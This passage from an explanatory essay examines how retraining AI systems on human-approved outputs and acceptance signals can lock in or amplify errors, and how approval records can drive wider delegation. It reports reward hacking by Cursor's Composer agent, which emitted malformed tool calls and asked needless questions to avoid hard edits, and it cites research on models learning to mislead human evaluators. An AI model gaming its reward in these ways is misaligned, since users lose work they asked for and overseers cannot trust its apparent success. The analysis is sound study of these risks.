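The accepted errors were not randomly distributed either. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. Ten of the roughly 14 users who worked with suggestions accepted it, so *p* was about 0.7 for this error, although the median user accepted only 17% of wrong matches. The simulated benefit of random corrections would be smaller in this case, because retraining would receive the same wrong answer from most users.

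*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar effect when language models produced the drafts. In its pre-registered experiment, 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Those who saw a model's suggestions did not work faster, but they felt more confident and chose labels closer to the model's. Scoring the model against these labels, instead of labels from people who had worked unaided, made its F1 much higher, by as much as 0.56 for some labels.

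This is the same pattern as the benefits office's 99.1%, observed with real annotators. In a subjective task, though, an accepted suggestion need not be an error, since annotators may have found the model's answer as good as their own. Even if no single label is wrong, the developers lose the range of opinion they were paying to collect.

### How far a bias can grow

If some labels in each round come from people who have not seen the model's output, they limit the drift. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, calculate how much. In each round, the training data gain *m* examples that people labelled independently and *k* that the current model labelled, without any correction. The calculation follows one statistic, such as the share of claims refused. Let *δ* be the most by which a trained model's share can differ from the share in its training data. Then, however many rounds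 there are, the model's share differs from the true one by at most

(*m* + *k*) / *m* × *δ*.

If the training data have settled at a distance *B* from the truth, a model trained on them is at most *B* + *δ* away. The new data mix *k* examples at that distance with *m* examples that match the truth, so *B* = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (*B* + *δ*), which simplifies to *B* = (*k* / *m*) × *δ*. Adding the model's own *δ* gives the formula, (1 + *k* / *m*) × *δ*.

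The size of *δ* depends on how the model labels ambiguous images. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of women in hospital clothes, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the picture to tell them apart. A model that always gives the likeliest answer labels every woman a nurse. If its labels make up half of the next dataset, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that labeled a random two-thirds of the women nurses would be right less often, but the share would stay at 67%. Training on the likeliest answer in each case can therefore do more harm than training on less accurate labels. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, a large initial *δ* correctly predicted a rapid rise in gender bias for a model that labels people's roles in pictures.

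If the benefits office had operators decide 500 of its 10,000 claims before seeing the system's proposal, and took the system's answer for the rest, *m* would be 500, *k* would be 9,500 and the factor would be 20. If training shifts the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point, the total drift is at most ten points, though it could be much smaller. With no independent labels, *m* is 0 and the formula sets no limit.

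The guarantee assumes that the population of claims does not change and that *δ* does not grow as the data accumulate. It also requires an accurate count of *m*. If the office counted all 10,000 approved decisions as human labels, *k* would be 0 and the factor 1, and the formula would seem to rule out amplification even though it was occurring.

### Repairing the training data

A stricter cut-off is the easiest remedy, and it worked in the intensive-care simulation, where Adam and colleagues let only false 1s into the training labels. In the benefits office, though, both kinds of error enter the record. If the office set a stricter cut-off for proposing refusals, the record would contain fewer wrong refusals but more wrong payments.

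A simpler model gives up accuracy that the organisation might have had with clean labels. Standard techniques that keep a large network from fitting individual examples seem a better first choice, because in the simulation they substantially slowed the deterioration and improved the model's performance at launch.

Removing only the wrong labels would be better still, but they are hard to find. Adam and colleagues tested three detection methods on credit-risk data, and none did better than chance. One probable reason is that such methods work best on labels that fit badly with the rest of the data, while a label from the model fits the model's own pattern.

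The blunter approach of discarding every case the model had marked as 1 worked best on the intensive-care data. Giving less weight to suspicious cases worked next best, but it made the model worse when there was no error amplification to correct. An organisation therefore needs some idea of whether errors are being amplified before it applies a correction.

Removing cases works less well when staff act on a prediction and prevent the event. Vaid and colleagues tried dropping the patients whose predictions staff had acted on, and also tried marking them in the data. In the mortality simulation, these methods mostly restored one measure of accuracy but not the lost specificity. Colacci and colleagues removed every patient who had triggered an alert and not deteriorated, and report that this may help. But it also makes alerts look more accurate than they are. Suppose 100 patients trigger alerts,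 of whom 40 deteriorate anyway, 10 stay well only because of the extra care, and 50 were never in danger. Removing the last two groups leaves only the 40 who deteriorated, so every alert in the training data appears correct, when the true figure is 50%.

All these repairs are easier if the organisation has recorded how each label was made. Levy and colleagues' platform stores whether each annotation was manual or suggested, so developers can train on the manual labels alone or count *m* and *k* correctly. Vaid and colleagues warn that hospitals which don't track the use of predictions may never be able to measure their effect, and that the altered records will stay in the archive permanently. But developers can't use a record of origin to tell a careful approval from a habitual one, because both would be stored as "suggested, then accepted".

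Labels are more independent of a model when people make them without first seeing its output. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators recorded their own answers before seeing a language model's. In texts on which the two had disagreed, people's labels from earlier routine work were usually right, but for most attributes people had found only about half of what was there. The model was still useful because it found some of what they had missed. Adam and colleagues suggest that hospitals have clinicians record their opinion before and immediately after seeing a prediction, for a random fraction of patients. Feng and colleagues cite a team that updated a model for delirium, a state of acute confusion, and kept its predictions from the people who assessed the patients.

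An independent opinion doesn't help when treatment prevents the predicted event, because the patient has still been treated. For these cases, Feng and colleagues consider withholding predictions for a random group of patients. This is the best solution statistically, but it leaves some patients without a warning that might have helped them, and the researchers say hospitals would first have to examine the ethics.

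A language model would be a much cheaper second reviewer than a person, but it also has to work without seeing the first answer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that models reviewing existing labels made corrections in 21.6% of cases when they worked without the earlier label and in 11.3% when they received it along with other background details. Those details differed between the two conditions, so the label may not account for the whole drop. When the models were told to reason step by step, they made corrections in 36.9% of cases without the earlier label and 22.5% with it.

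## Whether retraining on approved outputs corrects errors or keeps them

The operators in the invented benefits office caught 90 of the system's 600 errors, leaving 510 in the record. If a new system reproduced that record exactly, its operators would catch some of the 510, and after enough retrainings hardly any errors would remain. Yet Adam and colleagues' simulated models got worse with retraining. The outcome depends on how much the operators improve each round of outputs and how much of that improvement the next model learns.

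### Quality in, quality out

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, study a firm that trains each model on decisions its staff made with the previous model's help. Their example is a healthcare company with a diagnostic model. Finding out what was really wrong with every patient would cost too much, so the company treats its doctors' diagnoses as correct and judges each new model by how well it matches them.

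The *collaborative characteristic function* maps the quality of a model's outputs to the average quality of the decisions people make with that model's help. If people using a model of 80% quality make decisions of 85% quality on average, the function's value at 80% is 85%. On a graph with model quality on the horizontal axis and decision quality on the vertical axis, people improve on the model's outputs where the curve is above the diagonal and make them worse where it is below.

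Sühr and colleagues assume perfect learning, meaning each new model is exactly as good as the decisions it was trained on. The 85% decisions produce an 85% model, people using that model might make 88% decisions, and so on. This sequence of decision qualities is the *collaborative learning path*. A *stable point* is a quality that stays the same in every later round, and it always lies on the diagonal.

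The paper proves that if people improve every model, or at least never make one worse, quality never falls from one round to the next and eventually stabilizes. Likewise, if people worsen every model, or at least never improve one, quality never rises and eventually stabilizes. In the proof, each model starts from the quality of the last decisions, so nothing is lost between rounds. Quality also has a maximum, and the firm ignores changes below some minimum size, so quality can rise only a limited number of times. If that minimum were a tenth of a percentage point, quality starting at 80% could rise at most 200 times.

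A real curve may be above the diagonal for some models and below it for others. Retraining moves models towards a point where the curve crosses from above to below, so weaker models improve and stronger ones deteriorate. It moves models away from a point where the curve crosses the other way, so two firms with equally good staff could end up with models of very different accuracy because one launched a slightly worse model. Neither firm would know how accurate its model had become, because a model can match the staff's decisions equally well whether both are right 60% or 95% of the time.

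### When operators accept everything

If operators accept every output, decision quality equals model quality for every model, so the curve is the diagonal and every starting quality is a stable point. Retraining then corrects nothing, and a system stays at the quality it launched with, whether that was 94% or 60%.

"Stable" here means only that nothing moves the quality up or down. If a faulty update lowered it from 94% to 91%, the operators would approve the worse outputs, and the next model would learn from them and stay at 91%. Operators who corrected errors could bring the quality back up.

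### How much checking it takes

Most offices are somewhere between checking everything and checking nothing. A simple rule, invented here for illustration and not taken from Sühr and colleagues, shows how much the difference matters. Operators accept a share *a* of outputs unchecked and bring the rest to an average quality *h*. Then

next quality = *a* × current quality + (1 − *a*) × *h*.

If the system starts at 80%, with *a* = 0.5 and *h* = 100%, the decisions average 90%, and so does the next system. This halves the gap to *h*, from 20 points to 10. Each retraining multiplies the gap by *a*, so at *a* = 0.97 halving it takes about 23 retrainings, or 23 years for an office that retrains once a year.

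The right answers can also change, such as when a court reinterprets a benefit rule. Suppose these changes lower the system's quality by *d* points after each retraining, while operators who check a file apply the new rules. Each round's gap is then *a* times the previous one plus *d*. It stops changing when gap = *a* × gap + *d*, so the lasting gap is *d* / (1 − *a*).

| Share accepted unchecked (*a*) | Retrainings needed to halve the gap | Lasting gap if the answers move by *d* each round |
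|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2*d* |
| 0.85 | about 4 | about 7*d* |
| 0.97 | about 23 | about 33*d* |
| 1 | never halves | keeps growing |

If *d* is one point, a system at *a* = 0.97 ends up about 33 points worse than the operators who check it, and a system at *a* = 0.5 ends up two points worse.

*a* is the share of errors that operators approve, and it can't be worked out from the approval rate alone. Operators in the benefits office have a 99.1% approval rate and catch 15% of errors, as they would if they opened 15% of files at random and always found the mistake, so *a* is 0.85. The second invented office has an identical log, but its operators catch every error. *a* could be 0 there, and a single retraining would correct the system completely. For the same reason, nobody can use Anthropic's 97% approval rate as *a* in the formula.

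The rule depends on several assumptions, and perfect learning is probably the least realistic. If each new model is *c* points worse than the decisions it learned from, *c* has the same effect as *d* and leaves a lasting gap of *c* / (1 − *a*). In the benefits office, operators raise quality from 94% to 94.9%, so if retraining loses more than 0.9 points, the new system is worse than the old one. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect learning can turn an improving loop into a deteriorating one. Imperfect learning can also help if the new model turns out better than its labels.

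The loss *c* also makes it harder to choose how often to retrain. If an office retrains monthly instead of yearly, the right answers have less time to change between rounds, but the office incurs *c* twelve times as often.

The rule also assumes that the unchecked outputs are a random sample. If operators never open claims from people with two part-time jobs, *a* is 1 for those claims, and the system will keep counting those people's wages twice however much its average accuracy improves. The rule also treats *a* as fixed, but operators tend to check less as errors become rarer, so *a* may rise as the system gets better.

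The same factor, 1 / (1 − *a*), limits the drift in Taori and Hashimoto's calculation if *a* is the share of labels that come from the model.

In the rule, *a* determines how fast the system improves and *h* determines where it ends up. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove something similar for a linear model that developers retrain on its own outputs, discarding any that a *verifier* (a person or another model) rejects. The model improves at first but eventually converges on the verifier's judgment, including its mistakes, and a stricter verifier changes only how fast this happens.

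Yi and colleagues also trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits became clearer with a verifier but degraded severely without one. Under perfect learning, quality without a verifier should have stayed the same, so accepting every output may be worse in practice than the theory predicts.

### The knapsack experiment

To draw a real characteristic function, researchers need a task with known right answers. Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem, in which participants were given 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and had to pick the most valuable set within a weight limit. People find this hard, but a computer can calculate the best set, so the researchers could score each answer as a percentage of the maximum value.

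The study was completed by 1,408 people in the UK, and the analysis covers 1,289 of them. Participants had three minutes for each of ten problems. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose average quality ranged from 72% to 92%.

People working alone scored about 90%. Those with the weakest model scored 89.4%, more than 17 points above the model's own accuracy. Those with the strongest scored 92.6%, a gain of about half a point over the model, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The curve of assisted accuracy against model accuracy is therefore above the diagonal for most of the range and meets it at around 92%. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a firm could launch a model well below human level and, through retraining, end up with one slightly above human level.

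The curve is nearly flat. A difference of 20 points between models produced a difference of only about three points between the people who used them. A straight line through the two end points has a slope of about 0.16, which corresponds to *a* in the rule above. At that rate, a 72% system would come within about half a point of its final quality in two retrainings. In an office where *a* is 0.97, the curve almost follows the diagonal.

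Some participants submitted answers worth less than the model's, even though the screen showed both values. People followed better models more often, but when they didn't, they were also more likely to do worse than the model. The equilibrium would have been higher if everyone had submitted the better of their own answer and the model's. Software could make that choice automatically for a knapsack problem, but not for a benefit claim, which has no total value for comparing answers.

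The weakest model may also have done some harm. People who saw its suggestions scored 1.5 points lower than the comparison group, which saw none. That difference is not statistically significant, but the loss is 1.3 points and statistically significant in a regression that controls for the time people spent on each problem.

Paying people more for good answers made no detectable difference to their scores. Participants who could earn an extra 2p, 10p or 20p for each percentage point above 70% averaged between 88.6% and 90%, compared with 89.7% for those without a bonus. But none of these participants saw suggestions while solving the puzzles, so the result doesn't show whether money would make operators check outputs more carefully.

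The main limitation is that the study did not run the retraining loop. The six models whose suggestions participants saw had learned from optimal solutions, not from people's answers. Sühr and colleagues later trained other models on the participants' answers to check that the six had realistic levels of quality, but they did not run a second round in which people used the new models. They estimated the 92% figure from a line drawn through six points and call the study a proof of concept. The result also depends on how they score quality. When only perfect solutions count, people significantly improved on all six models, and the curve does not meet the diagonal anywhere in the tested range.

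### From puzzles to casework

The puzzle experiment makes it plausible that a retraining loop can improve even if the firm never sees a right answer, as long as people add their own information. It provides little evidence about whether office operators do so, because the participants had come to solve puzzles rather than approve someone else's solutions. They also spent about as long on each one regardless of the suggestions' quality, and they stopped after ten puzzles.

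Experiments on other tasks suggest that people don't improve every model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reviewed more than 100 studies. Where people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either on average, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. If a single task behaved like this average, its curve would be above the diagonal for models weaker than people and below it for stronger ones. Retraining would then improve weaker models and worsen stronger ones, moving both towards a quality close to what people achieve unaided.

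Newer systems have not obviously changed this. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reviews 420 papers on generative AI. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone, humans and AI together performed on average 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only a small part of that work.

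So an office whose system is better than its staff could lose quality when staff conscientiously correct its outputs. With a 95% system, *h* at 90% and *a* at 0.5, one retraining lowers quality to 92.5%, compared with 94.85% when *a* is 0.97. Habitual approval preserves a system's correct outputs as well as its errors. An office might want to rely on this, but it would first have to know that its system is better than its staff, and it can't learn that from its approval log.

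Even with outside help, an office may struggle to establish the right answers. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect model. The model's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the labels in the public collection that supplied the images. The model alone scored 70%, higher than the students scored with its help.

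A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing those labels. They classed 23 of the 50 as indeterminate. On the other 27, the model's help raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, an increase that was not statistically significant. The model had learned from labels in the same collection, so a student who copied one of its mistakes could be marked correct. A benefits office that used past decisions to measure its own curve would have the same problem. The new grades are also open to dispute, because the three readers often disagreed before they discussed the images.

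### When people follow predictions loosely

An operator who changes an output doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, treat such changes as random. Their simulated system predicts numbers, and they describe its users with two settings. *Usage* is the share of predictions that people use; the remaining records keep their original values. *Adherence* describes how closely people follow the predictions they use, on a reversed scale where 0 means exact copying and higher numbers mean looser following.

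Veprikov and colleagues track the differences between the model's predictions and the values in its current data. Their main theorem gives conditions under which these differences either shrink to zero or spread without limit. They associate shrinking differences with *concept drift*, a change in how the recorded answers relate to the facts of each case, and spreading differences with error amplification. In simulations with linear models and artificial data, the differences shrank towards zero under full usage with exact copying and grew under full usage with an adherence of 3. They hardly changed with usage at 0.1 and adherence at 0.9.

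The benefits office's manager would take shrinking differences for success, although the model is only converging on data that its own predictions have replaced.

The case with an adherence of 3 shows that a lower approval rate need not mean better training data. Random changes centred on the prediction add noise but no information about the right answer. An office whose operators changed outputs at random would log many overrides and still train a worse system. Low usage protects the data because most records never pass through the model, but an office that runs every claim through its system has a usage of 1 by design.

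Real operators are less consistent than the simulated ones. Veprikov and colleagues point out that people's adherence to predictions may change over time or depend on the prediction itself, and their simulations don't include either effect.

### A loop that faded

In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) measured one such loop in the US housing market. The property website Zillow publishes an estimate of each home's value, called the Zestimate. Sellers can consult it when they set a price, and Zillow then uses listing and sale prices to update its estimates for that home and similar ones. The researchers studied homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, and used sudden changes in Zillow's algorithm to separate the effect of the estimate from that of the home's real value.

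A 1% higher Zestimate raised a home's listing price by 0.733%. For a given listing price, it raised the sale price by 0.081%. Both effects are less than 1%, so an error shrinks at each stage. Zillow also averages over comparable homes, which dilutes an error in any one price. In Fu and colleagues' simulations, disturbances died out. They also found that when the start of the COVID-19 pandemic pushed prices unusually high in some zip codes and unusually low in others, the gaps between them disappeared within months.

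A home buyer who trusts an inflated estimate loses her own money, so she has a reason to check it. Most approvals lack this safeguard. A benefits claimant can appeal a wrong refusal, for example, but nobody has a similar reason to challenge a wrong payment.

*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) is less reassuring. In its theoretical model, even homeowners who fully understand the loop still rely somewhat on the estimates, which weakens the loop but doesn't eliminate it. Fu and colleagues have stronger evidence on local shocks because their data come from real sales. But a comparison between zip codes can't detect an error common to all of them. If the algorithm overpriced homes of a certain size by 5% everywhere, that error could persist without creating any gap between zip codes.

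## Products trained on whether users accept their suggestions

A label gives a model the answer it should have produced, whereas a reward only scores the answer it did produce. Training on rewards makes high-scoring answers more likely, regardless of why they scored well. If the score depends on whether the user accepts, a suggestion can score well because it is right, because it looks right, or because it appears when the user isn't reading closely. Doing nothing can also receive a score, so the model also learns when to act. The benefits office's system proposes a decision on every claim, however often its developers retrain it on labels. A system trained on acceptance could stop making proposals where operators tend to reject them.

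The companies that have described such training in most detail make programming tools.

### When showing nothing scores better

The Tab model in Cursor, a code editor, suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept with the Tab key or ignore by typing on. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) explains how the company trains the model on these reactions. The model varies its suggestions at random, and each update makes accepted ones more likely and rejected ones less likely. This works only with reactions to the current version, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can calculate the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At more than 400 million requests a day, that is at least 25 million requests per update.

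In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

If the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, then showing a suggestion is better than showing nothing only when *p*, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 25%. If the rewards were instead 0.25 for an acceptance and −0.75 for a rejection, the threshold would be 75%. Cursor's real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

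GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, once used a separate filter to control which suggestions it showed. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 facts, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's team guesses that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. Such a filter doesn't change the suggestions themselves, whereas Cursor's training changes the model that writes them.

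### Fewer suggestions, a higher accept rate

Cursor reports that its new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher accept rate. If both are relative changes over the same number of requests, users accepted about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main gain was that fewer unwanted suggestions distracted them. The figures don't measure whether the accepted code was correct, whether it stayed in the program or whether anyone finished sooner. They also don't distinguish how much of the higher accept rate came from better suggestions and how much from better timing.

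A product can raise its acceptance rate considerably just by choosing when to show suggestions. In *When to Show a Suggestion*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used two weeks of records from 535 Python programmers at Microsoft to predict which Copilot suggestions they would accept. Users had accepted 22.5% of the suggestions in the test data. The researchers calculated that Copilot could have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and that users had rejected 91.3% of those. Out of every 100 suggestions, users would then have seen about 47 and accepted about 18, a rate of 38%. (The researchers give 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate.) The acceptance rate would have risen by more than two-thirds without any suggestion getting better, and users would have lost four or five suggestions they had wanted out of every 100.

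Mozannar and colleagues would rather have measured the time a suggestion saves. In a simplified version of their formula, showing one saves time if

*p* > (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − fixing time),

where writing time is how long the programmer would take without the suggestion and fixing time is what an accepted suggestion still needs. If checking takes 5 seconds, with no wait, and the suggestion replaces 40 seconds of writing with 10 seconds of fixing, the threshold is about 17%. If it only saves 6 seconds of typing and needs no fixing, the threshold is 83%. A fixed threshold is therefore too strict for some suggestions and too lax for others. But the researchers could barely predict checking times from Copilot's logs, so they fell back on acceptance, which the logs do record.

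Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing. For 1,096 suggestions, 21 programmers labelled their own activity, such as thinking about their code or looking at documentation. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. A reward based on acceptance credits an accepted suggestion regardless of what the programmer was doing.

### Short fragments and long comments

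Suppose a model can write a five-line function, and each line has a 90% chance of being what the user wants, independently of the others. The whole function then has a 59% chance of being what the user wants, so a model that maximises acceptance would offer only the first line.

Mozannar and colleagues tested for a bias toward short suggestions by training a model to predict acceptance and using it to score pieces of correct solutions to 164 programming problems. The pieces of each solution started at the same point and ranged from a single word or symbol to all the remaining code. When the solution's opening lines were already in place, the highest-scoring piece covered no more than a fifth of the remaining code in over 60 problems, and in at least 40 it was only the first word or symbol. The bias did not appear when the model had only a description of the task. The model was trained on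 Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short to begin with. The researchers' warning about making acceptance a target rests on a simulation, because they didn't train a code-writing model on the scores.

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks how many of the accepted characters users keep. An early model trained with a new reward produced long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

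Acceptance can influence a product even if it isn't the training reward. GitHub trains the model behind Copilot's next edit suggestions on scores from another language model, but checks how often users accept or hide the suggestions before deciding which version to release. The November release showed suggestions 24.5% less often and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate than the version it replaced. By the same arithmetic as for Tab, users accepted 4% to 5% fewer suggestions in total. Developers had earlier complained of seeing too many, so this may well have been a good trade. But a company that releases whichever version's suggestions users accept most often is still selecting for acceptance, though more slowly than Cursor does.

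### Two ways around Composer's reward

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does whole tasks for a user by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a retrained version about every five hours, after testing it for serious regressions. It also describes two failures.

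The first problem involved malformed tool calls, which are requests to read a file or run a command that the software can't carry out. Cursor originally discarded examples containing these calls before training. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, a proper attempt risked a negative reward and a malformed call didn't, so Composer began to produce malformed calls. This could happen without training rewarding those calls, because making failed attempts less likely makes the alternatives relatively more likely. As a result, Composer avoided some of the hard tasks users had given it. Cursor fixed this by counting malformed calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

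The second problem was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer an incentive to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised.

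In both cases, Composer scored better by avoiding the work than by attempting something likely to fail, just as Tab scores better by showing nothing than by making a suggestion likely to be rejected. Showing nothing suits Tab because its users haven't asked for anything, but Composer's users had asked for the work to be done.

The same could happen in the benefits office if its system were rewarded for approvals and could refer claims to a clerk without penalty. Suppose 400 of its 600 errors fall on 2,000 difficult claims. If the system learned to refer all 2,000, it would make 200 errors on the other 8,000, operators would override 30 of them, and the approval rate would rise from 99.1% to 99.6%. This division of labour might be sensible, but it would have come about without a manager deciding on it.

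Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't. The researchers therefore describe each attempt to exploit the reward as a "bug report".

This is a reasonable argument for faults that users notice, and users will easily notice when the model asks a question instead of making an edit. Even so, Cursor says its own monitoring caught the second failure. Users don't complain about a security hole in code that looks fine, so the model is rewarded as if it had succeeded. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, is less optimistic in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). It calls users the most faithful judges of a coding agent's work, but argues that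 any measurable proxy for what people want becomes less accurate as training continues, so developers have to keep revising it.

### If users approve by habit

With Jain's numbers, a correct output that users always accept earns 0.75. If users miss 85% of wrong outputs, as the benefits office's operators do, a wrong output earns 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60 on average. Being correct then adds only 0.15, which is the share of wrong outputs that users catch. If users also rejected 20% of the correct outputs that looked unusual, looking ordinary would add 0.20 to a correct output's average reward. Training would then push harder towards familiar-looking outputs than towards correct ones.

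The threshold for acting would also stop working. If operators catch fewer than 75% of errors, even an output that is certain to be wrong has a positive expected reward, so the system would never do better by withholding it.

If operators accepted everything, no output would score better than any other. Training would push the system to act more often but wouldn't favour any particular kind of mistake. Training affects the content of outputs through the checks that people still make. If they reject obvious errors but don't check anything that takes long to read, training favours errors buried in long outputs. It also favours outputs that are tedious to correct, because an operator may accept a flawed draft if rejecting it means writing her own. Attentive users, by contrast, could push a system towards short suggestions that are easy to get right.

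All of this follows from the reward formula and what operators are known to miss. Nobody appears to have measured it in a live product by training one model on careful users' reactions and another on habitual approvers'. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports the closest experiment, which compared training on an imperfect reward with training on true correctness in question answering and programming. The imperfect reward led to much larger increases in both human evaluators' approval and the rate at which they approved wrong answers. The researchers conclude that it taught the models to exploit human weaknesses. Unlike habitual approvers, however, their evaluators were trying to judge the answers.

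*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes tests that Microsoft's engineers ran on Copilot users. Copilot normally displays the start of a suggestion as soon as it arrives. When the engineers made it wait for the whole suggestion, users accepted 10.2% fewer suggestions, partly because they saw 6.5% fewer, but the amount of accepted code still in place after five minutes didn't detectably change. So presentation can affect how many suggestions users accept without clearly changing how much code they keep. In this test, the engineers didn't measure habit or train a model on the difference in acceptance.

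Code suggestions may also be less prone to habitual approval than the outputs of most systems. A busy programmer can keep typing, which counts as a rejection, and users in Mozannar and colleagues' data rejected almost four out of five suggestions. Habitual approval is a greater risk where work stops until someone approves, as in the benefits office and with a coding agent's permission prompts.

### Whether the code survives

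Developers can check whether users keep the suggestions they accept. In another of Microsoft's tests, a single new model replaced two older ones. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, but the amount of accepted code still in place 30 seconds later fell by 13.3%, and the amount still in place after five minutes fell by 11.6%. Acceptance counts alone would not have shown this decline. After changes to how Copilot requested and displayed suggestions, the losses were 2% to 3%, too small to distinguish from zero.

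Within five minutes, a programmer has time to delete something she accepted too quickly, but often not to discover a bug. The measure also counts characters, so longer suggestions can raise it even if users keep the same proportion. In an earlier round, two versions passed all the numerical tests, but Microsoft staff then found that they inserted code in the wrong place and duplicated existing lines.

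*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes a system that ignores the click and trains the model on the code a programmer leaves after finishing a section. In tests with developers at Tencent Cloud, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. When users correct the model, it gets a right answer to learn from instead of only a score. But Dong and colleagues assume that users feel responsible for the result and fix what is wrong. If a user accepts a flawed suggestion and moves on, the code she leaves is another corrupted label. The rise in acceptance doesn't measure how often that happens.

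A later signal helps to the extent that errors surface before the reward is calculated. If operators catch 15% of errors at once and half of the rest surface in time, the effective catch rate is 57.5%. Waiting longer would raise that rate but conflicts with fast retraining. If Cursor released a new Composer every five hours, a bug that took a month to appear would count against a version about 140 releases old. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. A finished result also takes longer to check, so users may be more tempted to approve it unread.

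Signals that arrive after a decision can also favour one kind of error. Claimants challenge wrong refusals but not wrong payments, so a benefits system rewarded for decisions that nobody overturned would learn to pay when in doubt.

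## How a record of approvals leads to wider delegation

A record of approvals can also lead to delegation, even if nobody retrains the system. An operator can set a standing permission so that the system no longer needs her approval for a certain kind of action. An organisation can let a class of cases through without review. A vendor can change a default setting, which affects every customer who never chose their own. Each can cite a long record of approvals as a reason, so it matters what such a record proves.

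### The benefits office's 98% rule

Suppose the invented benefits office sorts its 10,000 claims into 8,000 simple ones, of which the system gets 2% wrong, and 2,000 complex ones, of which it gets 22% wrong. The system makes 160 errors on simple claims and 440 on complex ones, or 600 in all. To save time, the managers decide to stop reviewing any type of claim that operators approve more than 98% of the time in a year.

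| | Errors | Approval rate if operators catch 15% of errors | Approval rate if they catch 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple claims (8,000) | 160 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Complex claims (2,000) | 440 | 96.7% | 98.9% |

When operators catch 15% of the system's errors, the office stops reviewing simple claims but keeps reviewing complex ones, which seems about right. Then the operators get used to the system and catch only 5% of its errors. The approval rate for complex claims rises to 98.9%, and the office stops reviewing those as well, even though the system still gets 22% of them wrong.

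A type of claim passes whenever its error rate multiplied by the share of errors that operators catch is below 2%. Complex claims pass once operators catch fewer than about 9% of errors, and simple claims pass unless operators catch every error. Managers who use this rule can't tell whether the system has improved or operators have stopped looking for errors.

Waiving the review adds few errors. When the catch rate fell from 15% to 5%, the number of wrong decisions on complex claims rose from 374 to 418, and ending the review adds only another 22. But it also removes the chance to catch more errors. Operators who caught 60% of them would leave only 176. Their approval rate for complex claims would be about 87%, though, and managers who trusted that figure might wrongly conclude that the software had become less accurate.

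Delegating the simple claims could still be a good decision. Reviewing them properly, at ten minutes a file, would take more than 1,300 hours. If the office stopped reviewing them, and operators with more time for complex claims caught 60% of the errors in those, it would make 336 wrong decisions a year instead of the original 510. But the managers would have delegated both types of claim on the same evidence.

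The result also depends on how the office groups its claims. At a 15% catch rate, operators approve 99.1% of all claims, so a rule based on the office's overall approval rate would have ended all review in the first year. Grouping claims by type can also hide a problem. If half of the 160 errors on simple claims were among the same 200 claims, the system would be wrong on 40% of those, and nobody would notice from the 99.7% approval rate.

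### Standing permissions

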